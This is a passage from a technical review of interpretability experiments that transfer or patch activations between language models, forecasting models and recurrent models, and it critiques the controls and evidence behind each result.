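Replacement cut the number of outputs with the right answer from 35 to about one. The sender also wrote a note about the context, and the receiver answered from it. With the note, the receiver scored 8.3%, no better than by itself.

Most of the intervals are somewhat too narrow because Zhang and Xin pooled three runs on the same 396 questions and treated them as 1,188 separate comparisons. Zeros and plain replacement have the same average change, but the interval for zeros, which needed only one run, is about 1.7 times as wide. The drop for replacement is so large that the narrow interval doesn't matter there.

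### What each control excludes

A transfer can fail for a trivial reason, such as a bug in the code that overwrites the states. Putting the receiver's own states back through the same code left its score unchanged, which rules this out.

Length is another possible cause, because later layers add outputs of ordinary size to the residual stream and a state of length 0.85 soon makes up almost none of the sum. But rescaling the translated states to the receiver's length recovered only about two more answers, so the remaining error lies mainly in their direction. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity $c$ are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart, so at the average similarity of 0.974, a translated state rescaled to its target's length is still off by about 23% of that length. The 12% of variance that the map didn't explain could also include most of what the receiver uses to answer a particular question, because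 much of the other 88% probably reflects simple things such as the current token.

The random vectors rule out the possibility that any input of the right size would work. The zeros give the receiver's score with no information at that layer, and replacing its states with translated ones did not improve on that score.

As a control, Zhang and Xin used translated states from a different question to test whether a state carries anything specific to its own question. They paired questions whose prompts had the same length and dropped 13 that had no partner. States from the right question scored 0.3 or 0.8%, and states from the wrong question scored 0.5%. Zhang and Xin take the low score for the wrong question as a sign that the match between state and question matters, but the control can't detect a difference when every condition scores this close to zero.

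The addition looks harmless, but at a strength of 0.01, the added vector was at most about 1% as long as the receiver's state, even if the researchers rescaled it first. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a stronger and better-aimed addition could help.

### A receiver that rarely answers

The untouched receiver mentioned the right answer in fewer than one in eleven outputs, and no output in any condition consisted of the answer alone. The score looks even weaker after Zhang and Xin's audit of 65 outputs that contained the answer's letters. By their rules, 31 had the letters only inside some other string, 29 mentioned the answer by accident, and 5 were correct but wordy. All 5 came from the condition with the written note.

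So the fall from 8.8% to 0.3% may mostly reflect that the receiver stopped repeating words from the context. That is good evidence that the translated states disrupt the receiver, but not that the transfer lost a usable step of reasoning, because the sender may never have had one. Neither a success nor a failure here would count under Ding and colleagues' threshold of 80% accuracy without a patch.

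The receiver had also read the whole context, so a smaller model had little to add. Zhang and Xin limit their conclusion to one pair of models, one task and one layer, and say that stronger receivers could behave differently.

### Whole states in other pairs of models

Model stitching runs the lower layers of one network, translates the resulting states, and feeds them into the upper layers of another. Researchers have long used it on vision models to test whether two networks encode information similarly. Chen and colleagues applied it to language models, and their whole-state transfers did much less damage than the one in Pythia-410M.

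They trained one map $U$ from the smaller to the larger model and another, $D$, in the opposite direction. The training loss also rewards maps that undo each other:

$$\lVert U(h_A)-h_B\rVert^2 + \lVert D(h_B)-h_A\rVert^2 + \beta\left(\lVert D(U(h_A))-h_A\rVert^2 + \lVert U(D(h_B))-h_B\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the smaller and the larger model's states at the same token. Setting $\beta = 1$ worked well. The metric was cross-entropy loss on web text, which is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the true next token.

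| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller model's lower layers, larger model's upper layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals, which fits the GPT-2 pair best. In the other two pairs, the loss was 0.85 and 0.92 higher than the larger model's, so the stitched models gave the true next token a geometric mean of only 43% and 40% of the probability that the larger model gave it. The stitched model did not beat the smaller model alone in any pair, so any gain from the larger model's upper layers did not outweigh the harm from the translation.

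These hybrids still predict text, while Pythia-410M with translated states almost never produced an answer. The training targets may explain part of the difference, since Chen and colleagues used states at their natural length. The scoring also differs. Loss measures partial success on every token of ordinary text, and a model can predict most tokens fairly well from the last few words, but there is no partial credit on a question that requires combining two facts from a context.

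### Probes, sparse features and languages

Many uses of a map need only a few directions from it. A linear probe, for example, depends on one direction $w$ in the model it was trained on. To use the probe on a larger model, a researcher maps the larger model's state into the smaller model's state space and applies the probe there. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight classification tasks. On states mapped from Pythia-160M, the probes were about as accurate on average as probes trained on Pythia-160M.

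The results for sparse autoencoders were more mixed. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers often treat these directions as the model's features. Because the maps are affine, multiplying the weights of the smaller model's SAE by the maps converts it into an SAE for the larger model. The converted dictionary from Gemma 2 2B left 42% of the variance in the 9B model's states unexplained, twice the share in its own model. Converted dictionaries were still useful as a starting point for further training, and in Pythia they reduced the computation needed to reach a high-quality dictionary by 30 to 50%.

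Chen and colleagues also compared structural and semantic features in GPT-2. They had a language model write five variants of a sentence with the same structure but different content. Features active in every version, such as one that marks the last comma of a list, counted as structural, and the rest as semantic. Structural features kept their role fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or hardly at all.

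Steering gives a more direct test, because the mapped direction has to change what the target model writes. The researchers computed a direction $v$ for each of 20 European languages, as the difference between a model's average state on text in that language and on English text, scaled to unit length. At each token, they then set the state's component along $v$ to its usual value $\bar z$ for the language:

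$$h' = h + (\bar z - v^\top h)\,v$$

They recomputed $\bar z$ in the new model for each mapped direction. None of the 163 test prompts asked for another language. The table gives the share of Gemma 2 9B's answers that were in the intended language.

| Language | Direction from the 9B model | Direction mapped from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
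| Danish | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| Slovak | 40% | 1% |
| Estonian | 36% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

The mapping failed most clearly for Greek, the language for which the 9B model's own direction worked best. Mapped directions generally worked better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, the collection of web pages on which Chen and colleagues trained the maps. This is probably because a regression on mostly English text has little data on how the two models represent Greek or Estonian, so errors in those languages add almost nothing to its total error. Mapping from the 9B model to the 2B model worked better than the reverse. The 9B model's Greek direction, mapped into the 2B model, produced Greek in 48% of answers.

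French and Italian show the opposite pattern, for no obvious reason. The mapped directions can steer the 9B model into both languages, so the directions built in the 9B model itself must have been faulty. An average over all languages hides both kinds of exception.

Directions for formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the tokens marking the start and end of each chat turn. The maps' training data did not include these tokens, but the states used to compute the directions probably depend on them.

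### A steering direction in models of up to 235 billion parameters

Vitenko mapped a single direction, $N$, into much larger models. Reasoning models often stop to check their work in paragraphs that begin "Wait" or "But", and many of these checks change nothing. $N$ is meant to make Qwen3-1.7B continue with the solution instead.

Vitenko computed $N$ from 35 paragraph breaks in one worked solution, each just before such a check. At each break, one trained network described the model's state in words. Vitenko then replaced the description's prediction of what comes next with a standard text about continuing the derivation. A second network turned the original and edited descriptions back into states. $N$ is the average difference between these pairs of states, scaled to unit length.

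While a model reasons, the method adds the direction at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens:

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert N$$

For a larger model, $WN$ replaces $N$ and is again scaled to unit length. The last two models in the table are mixtures of experts, which use only about 3 and 22 billion of their parameters for each token. Tokens saved and the first accuracy column are measured on 400 questions from MATH, a collection of competition-style problems. The second accuracy column covers 128 harder competition problems.

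| Model | Strength $\alpha$ | Tokens saved | Accuracy, MATH | Accuracy, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (source) | 1.0 | 30.2% | −2.1 points | −7.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.5 | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The savings look stable across model sizes partly because of how Vitenko set the strength. Vitenko's rule was to take the values that kept accuracy within a point on development questions and use the one whose saving was closest to the small model's.

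The controls are better evidence that the direction transfers. Random directions from the small model, sent through the same maps, made the answers 3.5 to 7.2% longer. In the 8B and 30B models, Vitenko also built a direction from the model's own states, by subtracting the average state before a "Wait" paragraph from the average before an ordinary one. This direction cut token use by 26.7% and 25.9% respectively, less than the mapped $N$ did. So the effect didn't come from the maps or from the size of the added vector alone. For the 235B model, Vitenko ran only the random control, on development questions.

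In another check, Vitenko repeated the construction using the 8B model's own states and got nearly the same direction (cosine 0.958). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the states still went through the small model's two networks and the differences were mapped back through the same $W$.

The losses on harder problems suggest that the direction also removes checks that the model needs. The larger models already solved 98 to 99% of the 400 MATH questions, so their accuracy on those questions could hardly reveal this.

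### Why a direction asks less of the map

The Qwen maps predicted whole states poorly. From the 1.7B model's state, a ridge map explained 44% of the variance in the 8B model's unit-length states and 50% in the 30B model's. Adding a small neural network to the linear map raised these figures only to 47% and 51%, so a more flexible map would probably not have explained the rest. The map in Pythia explained 88% of the variance but still failed when its outputs replaced the receiver's states. The models and texts differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a close fit to whole states clearly does not decide whether steering works.

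Replacement puts the map's prediction in the place of the target's own state, with every error $\varepsilon$ that the prediction contains:

$$h' = W h_s + b = h_t + \varepsilon$$

Steering leaves $h_t$ where it is and adds a mapped difference to it. The constant $b$ drops out, because

$$(W h_1 + b) - (W h_2 + b) = W(h_1 - h_2)$$

Suppose a target state is $(2, 5)$, where the first number is the tendency to check again and the second is an intermediate result that the smaller model never computes. The map can at best predict the second number's average, say 3. Replacing the target state with the map's output then gives $(2, 3)$, which loses the intermediate result. Adding a mapped direction that lowers the first number by 1 gives $(1, 5)$ and leaves the intermediate result unchanged.

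Something like this must happen whenever the source has fewer dimensions than the target. Pythia-160M's states have 768 dimensions and Pythia-410M's have 1,024. When states are translated from the smaller model to the larger one, they don't vary with the input along at least 256 directions of the larger space (before any rescaling), so replacement deletes everything the receiver normally encodes there.

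In *VERS*, however, steering at $\alpha = 1$ adds a vector as long as the state itself. This works partly because models can tolerate large irrelevant changes at a few positions. In Qwen3-1.7B, adding random vectors of that length at the paragraph breaks, about 3 to 5% of tokens, changed accuracy by less than half a point. If the mapped direction is partly wrong, the wrong part may do equally little harm. In Pythia-410M, by contrast, replacing the states with random vectors at what seems to be every prompt position left no correct answers.

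Steering also has an easier goal than replacing a state, which has to lead the model to one particular answer. Many different changes would make a model write German or stop checking its work, and the researcher can adjust the strength of a change until it has that effect.

The addition in Pythia was not a test of this kind, because Zhang and Xin added translated states rather than differences between them. Much of what they added was therefore probably common to all states. They recommend training the map on how well the receiver performs with the translated states. Chen and colleagues had considered training on next-token prediction but decided against it, because it takes more compute and matching the states seemed sufficient. Matching was sufficient for probes and common languages. The losses in Pythia and Gemma leave open the possibility that training on next-token prediction would work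 better for whole states, but none of these experiments tried it.

### A map from a paragraph break to a text

A map can also carry states from a language model to another kind of model. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov and colleagues trained one from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to SONAR, a text autoencoder that encodes text as a vector of 1,024 numbers and decodes such vectors back into text. They used Llama's activations at a paragraph break to predict the SONAR vector of the next paragraph, then decoded the prediction. They call this method the TAE ParaScope, and a separate version places the state in a blank prompt.

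The map's input is the 24 vectors that the attention and the MLP add to the residual stream in the last 12 layers. The researchers shifted and scaled every coordinate to a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so that coordinates with large values would not dominate. They trained the map on 100,000 paragraphs. With 3,072 numbers per vector, it has about 75 million weights, so it has a lot of capacity to learn which paragraphs tend to follow which kinds of text. A larger, non-linear network did no better.

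GPT-4o-mini, which also judged the blank-prompt test, rated 76% of the decoded texts as being on a related subject or closer. At least basic details matched in 57%, about as often as with the blank prompt, and only 3% shared details with supporting facts. Encoding and decoding the true paragraph with SONAR gave a similarity of 0.94, far above the map's 0.55, so SONAR itself is not the main obstacle.

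The printed examples show the same division. For the paragraph on migraine triggers, the map produced repetitive text about managing migraine symptoms, whereas the blank prompt had produced advice about sleep. For the paragraph on a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, the map produced text about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne. The subject was evidently available at the paragraph break even when the blank prompt did not elicit it.

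The method shows what a trained map can decode from the state, but not whether Llama uses that information there, because the decoded vector never goes back into the language model. As with the blank prompt, the preceding paragraphs may also account for much of the subject match.

The researchers then tried to decode the plan of a whole document from the newline after the request, before Llama had written anything. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarised each finished document in four or five points, and a linear map of the same design predicted the SONAR vector of that outline. The judge found at least a moderate subject match in 54% of cases and at least minimal shared details in 24%. An outline about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, was decoded as one about small dinosaurs, and the decoded version of an outline about student debt ended by repeating "Increased Expenditure"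 line after line.

Even the subject matches are weak evidence of a plan, because each request already gave the document's title and a rough list of its topics. The details may be poor because Llama had not determined them yet, because they are not linearly decodable, or because SONAR, which was built for single sentences, struggles with outlines.

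## Transferring activation statistics in forecasting models

A forecasting model continues a series of numbers much as a language model continues a text, so researchers can patch its activations in the same way. In *time2time*, Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) moved the mean and spread of the activations over a whole window, rather than the state of any particular position. They wanted to know whether forecasting models learn a concept of a market crash, and whether implanting it in a quiet period would simulate a crash.

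The experiments used two kinds of pretrained model. Toto Open-Base-1.0 has 103 million parameters and is a decoder-only transformer, like most current language models. Chronos-T5 is an encoder-decoder, in which one network processes the history and another generates the forecast. The experiments included four sizes of Chronos-T5, from 8 to 710 million parameters.

### Moving a mean and a spread

Let $h_{s,i}$ be the source run's state at position $i$ after some layer, and $T$ the number of positions. The researchers first compute the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate over the window:

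$$\mu_s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} h_{s,i}, \qquad \sigma_s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(h_{s,i}-\mu_s)^2}$$

In the target run, they standardise the states with the target's own mean and standard deviation, then apply the source's:

$$h'_i = \frac{h_{t,i}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t+\epsilon}\odot\sigma_s+\mu_s$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The layers above then compute the forecast as usual. This transfer is meant to keep the target's pattern over time and change only its average and scale, whereas replacement would discard the target's states and a blend would dilute them.

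The data were daily closing values of the NASDAQ-100, a stock index dominated by technology companies. Each window covered 128 calendar days, with weekends and holidays filled in from the previous day. Three windows came from calm periods in 2007, 2017 and 2019, and three from the crashes of 2000, 2008 and 2020. The main experiments intervened at layer 8 in both models.

### What the forecasts did

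Both models forecast a sharp fall when activation statistics from a crash were put into a calm window. The forecast downturn weakened or disappeared when calm statistics were put into a crash window. Sanyal and colleagues also transferred statistics between crashes. Statistics from 2000 produced steeper declines than those from 2008, and statistics from 2020 produced milder ones. All four sizes of Chronos responded in the same direction when the researchers put 2008 statistics into the 2017 window.

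The paper presents these results as plots with 50% and 90% prediction intervals. It gives no numbers for the size of the forecast changes, so the plots are the only support for its claim that the shifts in Toto and Chronos are of comparable magnitude. It also has no sham transfer, random vectors or norm-matched control. The lack of a norm-matched control matters because the researchers claim that the length of the activation vector encodes a crash's severity, but a large disturbance alone might lower the forecast.

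### Two positions in Toto

Toto groups 64 consecutive values into a patch and computes one state per patch, not one per day. *time2time* uses 128 days so that the model processes exactly two patches, but its equations describe an activation tensor with one position per time step. If each patch has one state, as *Timestral* (2026) describes for models of this type, the tensor inside Toto's layers has only two positions. This has a consequence that *time2time* doesn't mention.

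Take one coordinate with the values $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the target and $b_1$ and $b_2$ in the source. The target's mean is $(a_1+a_2)/2$ and its standard deviation is $|a_1-a_2|/2$. If the two values differ and $\epsilon$ is negligible, standardising them always gives $+1$ for the larger and $-1$ for the smaller. Rescaling then gives

$$\frac{b_1+b_2}{2}\pm\frac{|b_1-b_2|}{2}$$

which are simply the source's own two values. The target decides only which position gets the larger one. For example, a target of $(3, 7)$ and a source of $(10, 4)$ give $(4, 10)$. If the target had been $(7, 3)$, the result would have been $(10, 4)$, an exact copy of the source. (Dividing by $T-1$ in the standard deviation, as some software does by default, changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels.)

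In the 128-day tests, Toto's upper layers receive almost nothing from the target except one binary choice per coordinate. Where source and target change in the same direction from the first patch to the second, the transfer replaces the target's values with the source's. Elsewhere it inserts the source's two values in swapped order, so the state at the second position may combine parts of both source patches. Toto forecasts the next patch from the last position, so one would expect its forecast after such a transfer to resemble the source's future. Comparing this forecast with Toto's ordinary forecast for the crash window would be more informative. If the two match, the mean and the spread have no special role.

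This doesn't apply to the synthetic series the researchers also tested, which had 256 steps and therefore four patches. Standardising four values fixes their mean and spread but leaves two degrees of freedom, so more of the target remains.

It also doesn't apply to Chronos-T5, which scales and quantises individual values instead of grouping them into patches (*Chronicle*, 2026). *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) gives the number of possible bins as 4,096. A 128-day window has 128 positions, one token per day, and standardising them preserves the shape of each coordinate's path through the window. The Chronos results are therefore the better test of whether means and spreads can steer a forecast, though the paper doesn't say whether layer 8 is in the encoder or the decoder.

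### A crash, or a falling and volatile series

A model can forecast a decline after this transfer without having a concept of a crash. The crash windows contain falling prices and large daily swings. If the transferred statistics encode a downward trend and high volatility, a model that continues trends will forecast a fall, and its prediction intervals will widen. The recent price level could also contribute. Chronos scales each series before processing it, which removes the absolute price, but the last values of a crash window can still be far below the window's average.

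Trend is easy to encode. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on PatchTST, a smaller forecasting transformer that uses 16-step patches. Before the first layer, the probes identified whether a patch was rising or falling with 94.9 to 99.9% accuracy. For volatility and two related properties, they reached only 27.7 to 54.9%, against 25% by chance, and the first layer raised their average accuracy by 26.7 percentage points. If Toto is similar, trend and volatility should be available well before layer 8.

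Toto also uses trends. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) changed one property of an artificial series at a time in nine forecasting models and measured whether the forecast changed as it should. When they changed the slope of a linear trend, Toto's forecast moved 90% as much as that of a reference forecaster that knew the type of series. The response was less reliable on real data. Adding trends to series from electricity transformers moved the typical model's forecast in the wrong direction, while adding them to electricity consumption or weather data mostly moved it in the right one. Nobody has run this test on the NASDAQ windows.

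The ranking of the crashes also fits the simpler explanation. The index fell further in the 2000 window than in the 2008 one. The 2020 window runs until 6 June, by which time the index had regained its losses, so its second patch consists mostly of a strong recovery. That would explain why its statistics produced the mildest forecasts.

The synthetic crashes don't separate the two explanations either. Sanyal and colleagues generated them with a severity factor $s$ that together makes the drift more negative, the volatility higher, and the sudden drops larger and more frequent. By their formulas, the average change in the log-price over 256 steps corresponds to a fall of about 5% at $s=0.2$, 37% at $s=1$ and 77% at $s=2$. The forecasts fell more steeply as $s$ rose, but the forecasts of a model that only extends trends would too. It would help to vary the properties separately, for instance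 with a smooth decline that ends at the same price as the crash, or with a volatile series that ends where it began.

The researchers also cite the similarity of Toto's states as evidence for a crash concept. The cosine similarity between its states for the 2000 and 2008 crashes rose from 0.19 at layer 1 to 0.97 at layer 11. But the similarity between its states for the 2008 crash and the calm of 2017 also rose, from −0.31 to 0.74. The researchers write in their workshop slides that opposing regimes become "increasingly orthogonal in deeper layers", which would mean a similarity near zero. The paper describes such a pattern after reducing the states to their 20 main components, but the full states become more alike with depth whether the regimes match or differ.

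Steering a forecast is also weak evidence about what a model normally represents. *SteerCast* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers edited activations so that a model forecast a wave after a constant signal. Yang and colleagues computed edits to the hidden state that would produce a chosen forecast change, and found effective edits for all 63 combinations of model and property they tested. When they changed the property in the input instead, the hidden states moved in directions almost unrelated to the computed edits (median cosine 0.028). In most cases, edits computed for mismatched targets had an equally compact structure. This objection applies less to *time2time*, because its statistics come from real windows instead of an optimisation, but it still needs a comparison with declines that are not crashes.

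### Transferring a rule at three positions

An experiment by Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, avoids most of these problems. It changes three positions instead of one, but it isolates what the transfer carries better than any other forecasting experiment of this kind. The researchers generated artificial series whose next value depends on an earlier one. In the simplest type,

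$$x_t = s\,a\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,\varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise, $a$ is the strength of the dependence and $s$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. With $s=+1$ the next value tends to have the same sign as the last, and with $s=-1$ the opposite sign. Both rules produce series with mean zero, variance one and no trend, so a transfer of level or volatility can't explain a rule-specific effect.

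They chose the last 96 observations of each test series so that these left the rule uncertain, and only the earlier history settled it. In TimesFM 2.5, a decoder-only model that uses patches, those 96 observations fill the last three tokens. The researchers ran the model on four other series with the same rule, once with 512 observations ($D_j$) and once with only the last 96 of these ($B_j$). The average difference between the states at the last three tokens captures what the longer history adds:

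$$\Delta h = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\left[h(D_j)-h(B_j)\right]$$

They used this difference, taken after the sixth block, in two ways. For a transfer, they gave the model only 96 observations of a new series and added the difference to the resulting states. For a recovery, they gave the model all 512 observations of the new series, replaced the states at the three tokens with those from the short run to erase the history's contribution there, and then added the difference from the other series.

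The table gives the next-step forecast error as a fraction of the error from repeating the last value. The averages cover three types of series, three strengths and two sets of donors.

| What the researchers added | Transfer into short input | Recovery in long input |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.278 | 0.258 |
| Difference from the same rule | 0.257 | 0.237 |
| Same rule, earlier history shuffled | 0.268 | 0.251 |
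| Difference from the opposite rule | 0.303 | 0.292 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.315 | 0.295 |

The transfer reduced the error by 7.5%, and the recovery undid 41.7% of the damage from the erasure. The model's error was 0.208 with its own 512-step history intact, so the transfer supplied about 30% of the benefit of that history. The rest may lie in other layers or positions, or be specific to the series.

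The opposite-rule control is the most convincing because it keeps the new series fixed and changes only the donors' rule. Same-rule donors did better than opposite-rule donors in all 324 comparisons, which included other layers and strengths. Random vectors harmed the forecasts more than opposite-rule donors did, so outperforming them is weaker evidence. Shuffling the donors' earlier observations destroys the order that reveals the rule, yet shuffled donors still gave about half the gain in the transfer and a third in the recovery. Part of the improvement therefore doesn't come from the rule, and may be a general adjustment to a longer history. Dai and colleagues separated this common shift from the rule-dependent part of the error, which improved in every condition, even relative to shuffled donors.

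In Chronos 2, a newer model that uses patches, the same-rule transfer barely changed the error (from 0.28774 to 0.28776), although it still beat the opposite-rule transfer. The recovery lowered the error by 6.0%. The history's contribution seems to help Chronos 2 mainly when the rest of the long input is present.

### Single steps in recurrent and state-space models

State-space models such as Mamba have no key-value cache that could hold extra copies of the same information. They pass information from one position to the next through a recurrent state. In each layer,

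$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input, $y_t$ its output and $s_t$ its memory. Replacing $s_t$ in all layers at one step would therefore replace nearly everything the model retains from earlier steps. That would be an unusually clean test of a single step, but the available experiments on Mamba do something else.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) patched a single position in Mamba-130M, replacing a layer's output rather than the recurrent state. The tasks were deciding whether a count is odd or even (Parity) and processing nested brackets of two kinds (Dyck-2). Replacing the output of layer 22 at the position where the model answers restored 97.5% (±4.4) of the logit gap on Parity and 98.4% (±0.7) on Dyck-2, over four training seeds with 200 pairs each. These scores are high partly because only one more block follows. Recovery at layer 23,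 the last layer, was exactly 100%, as it must be. The experiment shows that a late layer's output nearly suffices for the answer, but it doesn't show how the model carries the count through the sequence.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, edited the recurrent state, but at every position of the prompt. They shifted it from one concept's direction towards another's, with random directions of matched size as controls. Some questions depended on a concept that the prompt described but did not name, such as a country whose language the model had to give. Changing the country from Brazil to Mexico should change the answer to Spanish, but such edits often made the models output the new concept itself, here "Mexico". Editing the state could thus make a model name a concept without using it in the next step of the reasoning.

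A swap at a single moment did work in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), which studies a reinforcement learning agent that periodically compresses its experience into a summary. At one such point, the researchers replaced the agent's summary with one from another task and left everything else unchanged. In a game where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, it went to the other task's key location on its next attempt far more often than it did with its own summary or an empty one. It also opened fewer doors over the rest of the task than it did with an empty summary. In a counting task, it answered with the other task's counts until it next rewrote the summary.

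## Testing a transferred state by what the model does later

The counting agent gave the other task's answers only until it rewrote its summary, so a test that ended with its first answer would have missed how briefly the transfer lasted. Most experiments end with the first answer or the first stretch of text after the transfer, but two states that produce the same answer now can lead to different responses to later input.

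Suppose two observers watch coins whose chances of heads are unknown, and both consider every chance equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, an observer should predict heads with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This is 0.5 for an observer who has seen 4 heads in 8 tosses and also for one who has seen 32 heads in 64. If each then sees 12 heads in 16 more tosses, the first observer's prediction rises to $17/26 = 0.65$, but the second's rises only to $45/82 = 0.55$. The observers were in different states before the extra tosses, but comparing only their first predictions would not have shown this.

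### How much evidence a state is worth

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this difference in language models. They gave a model a record of tosses, appended $m$ new ones, and read off its prediction, either as the probability of heads as the next token or as an estimate that the model states. They then fitted

$$p = c + a\pi + S\kappa$$

where $\pi$ is the share of heads in the old record and $\kappa$ the share in the new tosses. The slope $S$ measures how far new evidence moves the prediction, and $a$ measures how much of the old record remains in it. For the ideal observer, $a = n/(n+m+2)$ and $S = m/(n+m+2)$, so

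$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S} = n$$

The quantity $w$ is the weight of the belief, measured in tosses. With 16 new tosses, $S$ should be 0.62 after a record of 8 tosses and 0.20 after a record of 64. Some models pull all their probabilities towards 0.5, but this shrinks both slopes by the same factor and leaves $w$ unchanged.

A list of 64 coin tosses and a sentence giving the number of heads and tails are the same evidence to an ideal observer. Li and colleagues chose pairs of such prompts on which a model's current estimates agreed within two percentage points, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list. In Qwen3.8-27B it moved 2.5 times as far after the list as after the summary, and in Qwen3-32B it moved about equally after both. Across nine open-weight models with 8 to 397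 billion parameters, 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 when listed and as 9 to 151 when summarized, and larger models did no better. When three of the models first wrote out their reasoning, which nearly always included the numbers of heads and tails, 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67 in either form.

### An edit that new evidence erases

The same measurement can test an edit to the activations. Li and colleagues took the average difference between the states for records with 75% and with 25% heads, then added or subtracted it once at the last 4 or 16 positions of a 16-toss record. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, this shifted the current prediction by 89 to 154% of the difference between the predictions for the natural records. The edit therefore passes a test that checks only the first answer.

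They then appended either 16 new tosses or a passage of the same length about a town library. The table gives the share of the effect that remained. Its ranges cover different layers and numbers of edited positions, but the library passage was used only after edits at four positions.

| Share of the effect that remains | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, after new tosses | −0.05 to 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.24 | 0.34 to 0.61 |
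| Natural record, after new tosses | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Edit, after the library passage | 1.56 to 1.66 | 1.00 to 1.07 | 0.59 to 0.60 |
| Natural record, after the library passage | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The passage works as a sham for the later input. If the edit faded simply because more tokens followed it, the library text would have weakened it as much as the tosses did. In the two smaller models it didn't, so the new evidence itself must be what removes the effect. (The researchers suggest that the edit's share exceeds 1 in Llama because the passage draws attention away from the rest of the record, which leaves the edited positions with more influence.)

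Qwen3.8-27B kept the edit at least as well as it kept a natural record. Three of every four of its layers carry a recurrent state instead of attending to earlier positions, which may help the edit persist. But it is also newer and larger than the other two models, and Li and colleagues say that their comparison can't separate the effect of its architecture from that of its generation.

### The end of a long record in a short one

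To find where a model stores the amount of evidence in a long record, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last one or four positions of a 64-toss record into the corresponding positions of an 8-toss record, over a band of middle layers. In the most useful condition, both records had the same share of heads, so they differed mainly in their amount of evidence, and the copying should have had little effect on the current prediction. If the final positions held a running count that later layers use, new tosses should then have changed the model's predictions less, as they do after a long record.

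It went on updating like the short record. The table gives the weight $w$ under 16 new tosses.

| Record | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tosses, sham transplant | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 tosses, one position copied | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| 8 tosses, four positions copied | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 64 tosses | 17.2 | 21.3 |

In Qwen3.8-27B, the four-position transplant closed −1.1% of the gap between the short and the long record (95% interval −4.0 to 1.6%). The evidence from Llama is weaker because the researchers did not keep the readouts needed for intervals. In Qwen3-8B, a record of 64 tosses was worth 5.9 and a record of 8 was worth 7.2, so the long record had no extra weight to transfer and the transplant could not be tested.

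The sham row is needed because these models don't give 8 tosses a weight of 8. Without it, a reader could mistake the 1.8 in Qwen3.8-27B for damage from the transplant, when the sham left the record at 2.0. The paper doesn't say what the sham transplant copied. Copying the recipient's own states back would test only the code, while using states from another 8-toss record would also test whether any foreign vector changes how the model updates.

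Transferring states from sources with a different share of heads also shifted the prediction only a little towards the source's. The shift was between −2% and 5% of the natural difference in Llama, where every interval included zero, and at most 14% in Qwen3.8-27B.

### Why the old behaviour comes back

In Llama, the four-position transplant did some harm at first, removing about half of the influence that the recipient's own record had on the current prediction. After 16 new tosses, most of the harm had gone, and the slope of the prediction on the old record was 0.19, compared with 0.21 after the sham.

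This recovery fits the architecture. The transplant changes at most four positions, so if each outcome is one token, the other four outcomes of the short record keep their states, keys and values at every layer. The new tosses come later in the text, and the model attends to those unchanged outcomes as it computes a state for each toss. When it answers, it can attend to both the unchanged outcomes and the new states derived partly from them. The late swaps in latent reasoning failed for a similar reason, because usable copies of the old result remained in the cache.

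Li and colleagues tested directly whether Llama needs the earlier outcomes. They took records of 64 tosses and used the attention mask to hide the first 48 outcomes from every position after the record. They computed the record as usual, so the states at the 16 visible outcomes could still include information from the hidden ones. If those states had contained a running summary, hiding the earlier outcomes should have had little effect. Instead, the slope on the record fell from 0.70 to 0.24, and the record's weight fell from 14.4 to 4.2 tosses, below the 6.6 of an ordinary 16-toss record. Hiding only the first 16 outcomes changed neither the slope nor the weight.

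They conclude that these models keep no count of the evidence behind a prediction and instead estimate it from the text each time. If that is right, no vector at the end of a record could transfer the record's weight, because that weight depends on 64 tokens that the recipient's prompt doesn't contain.

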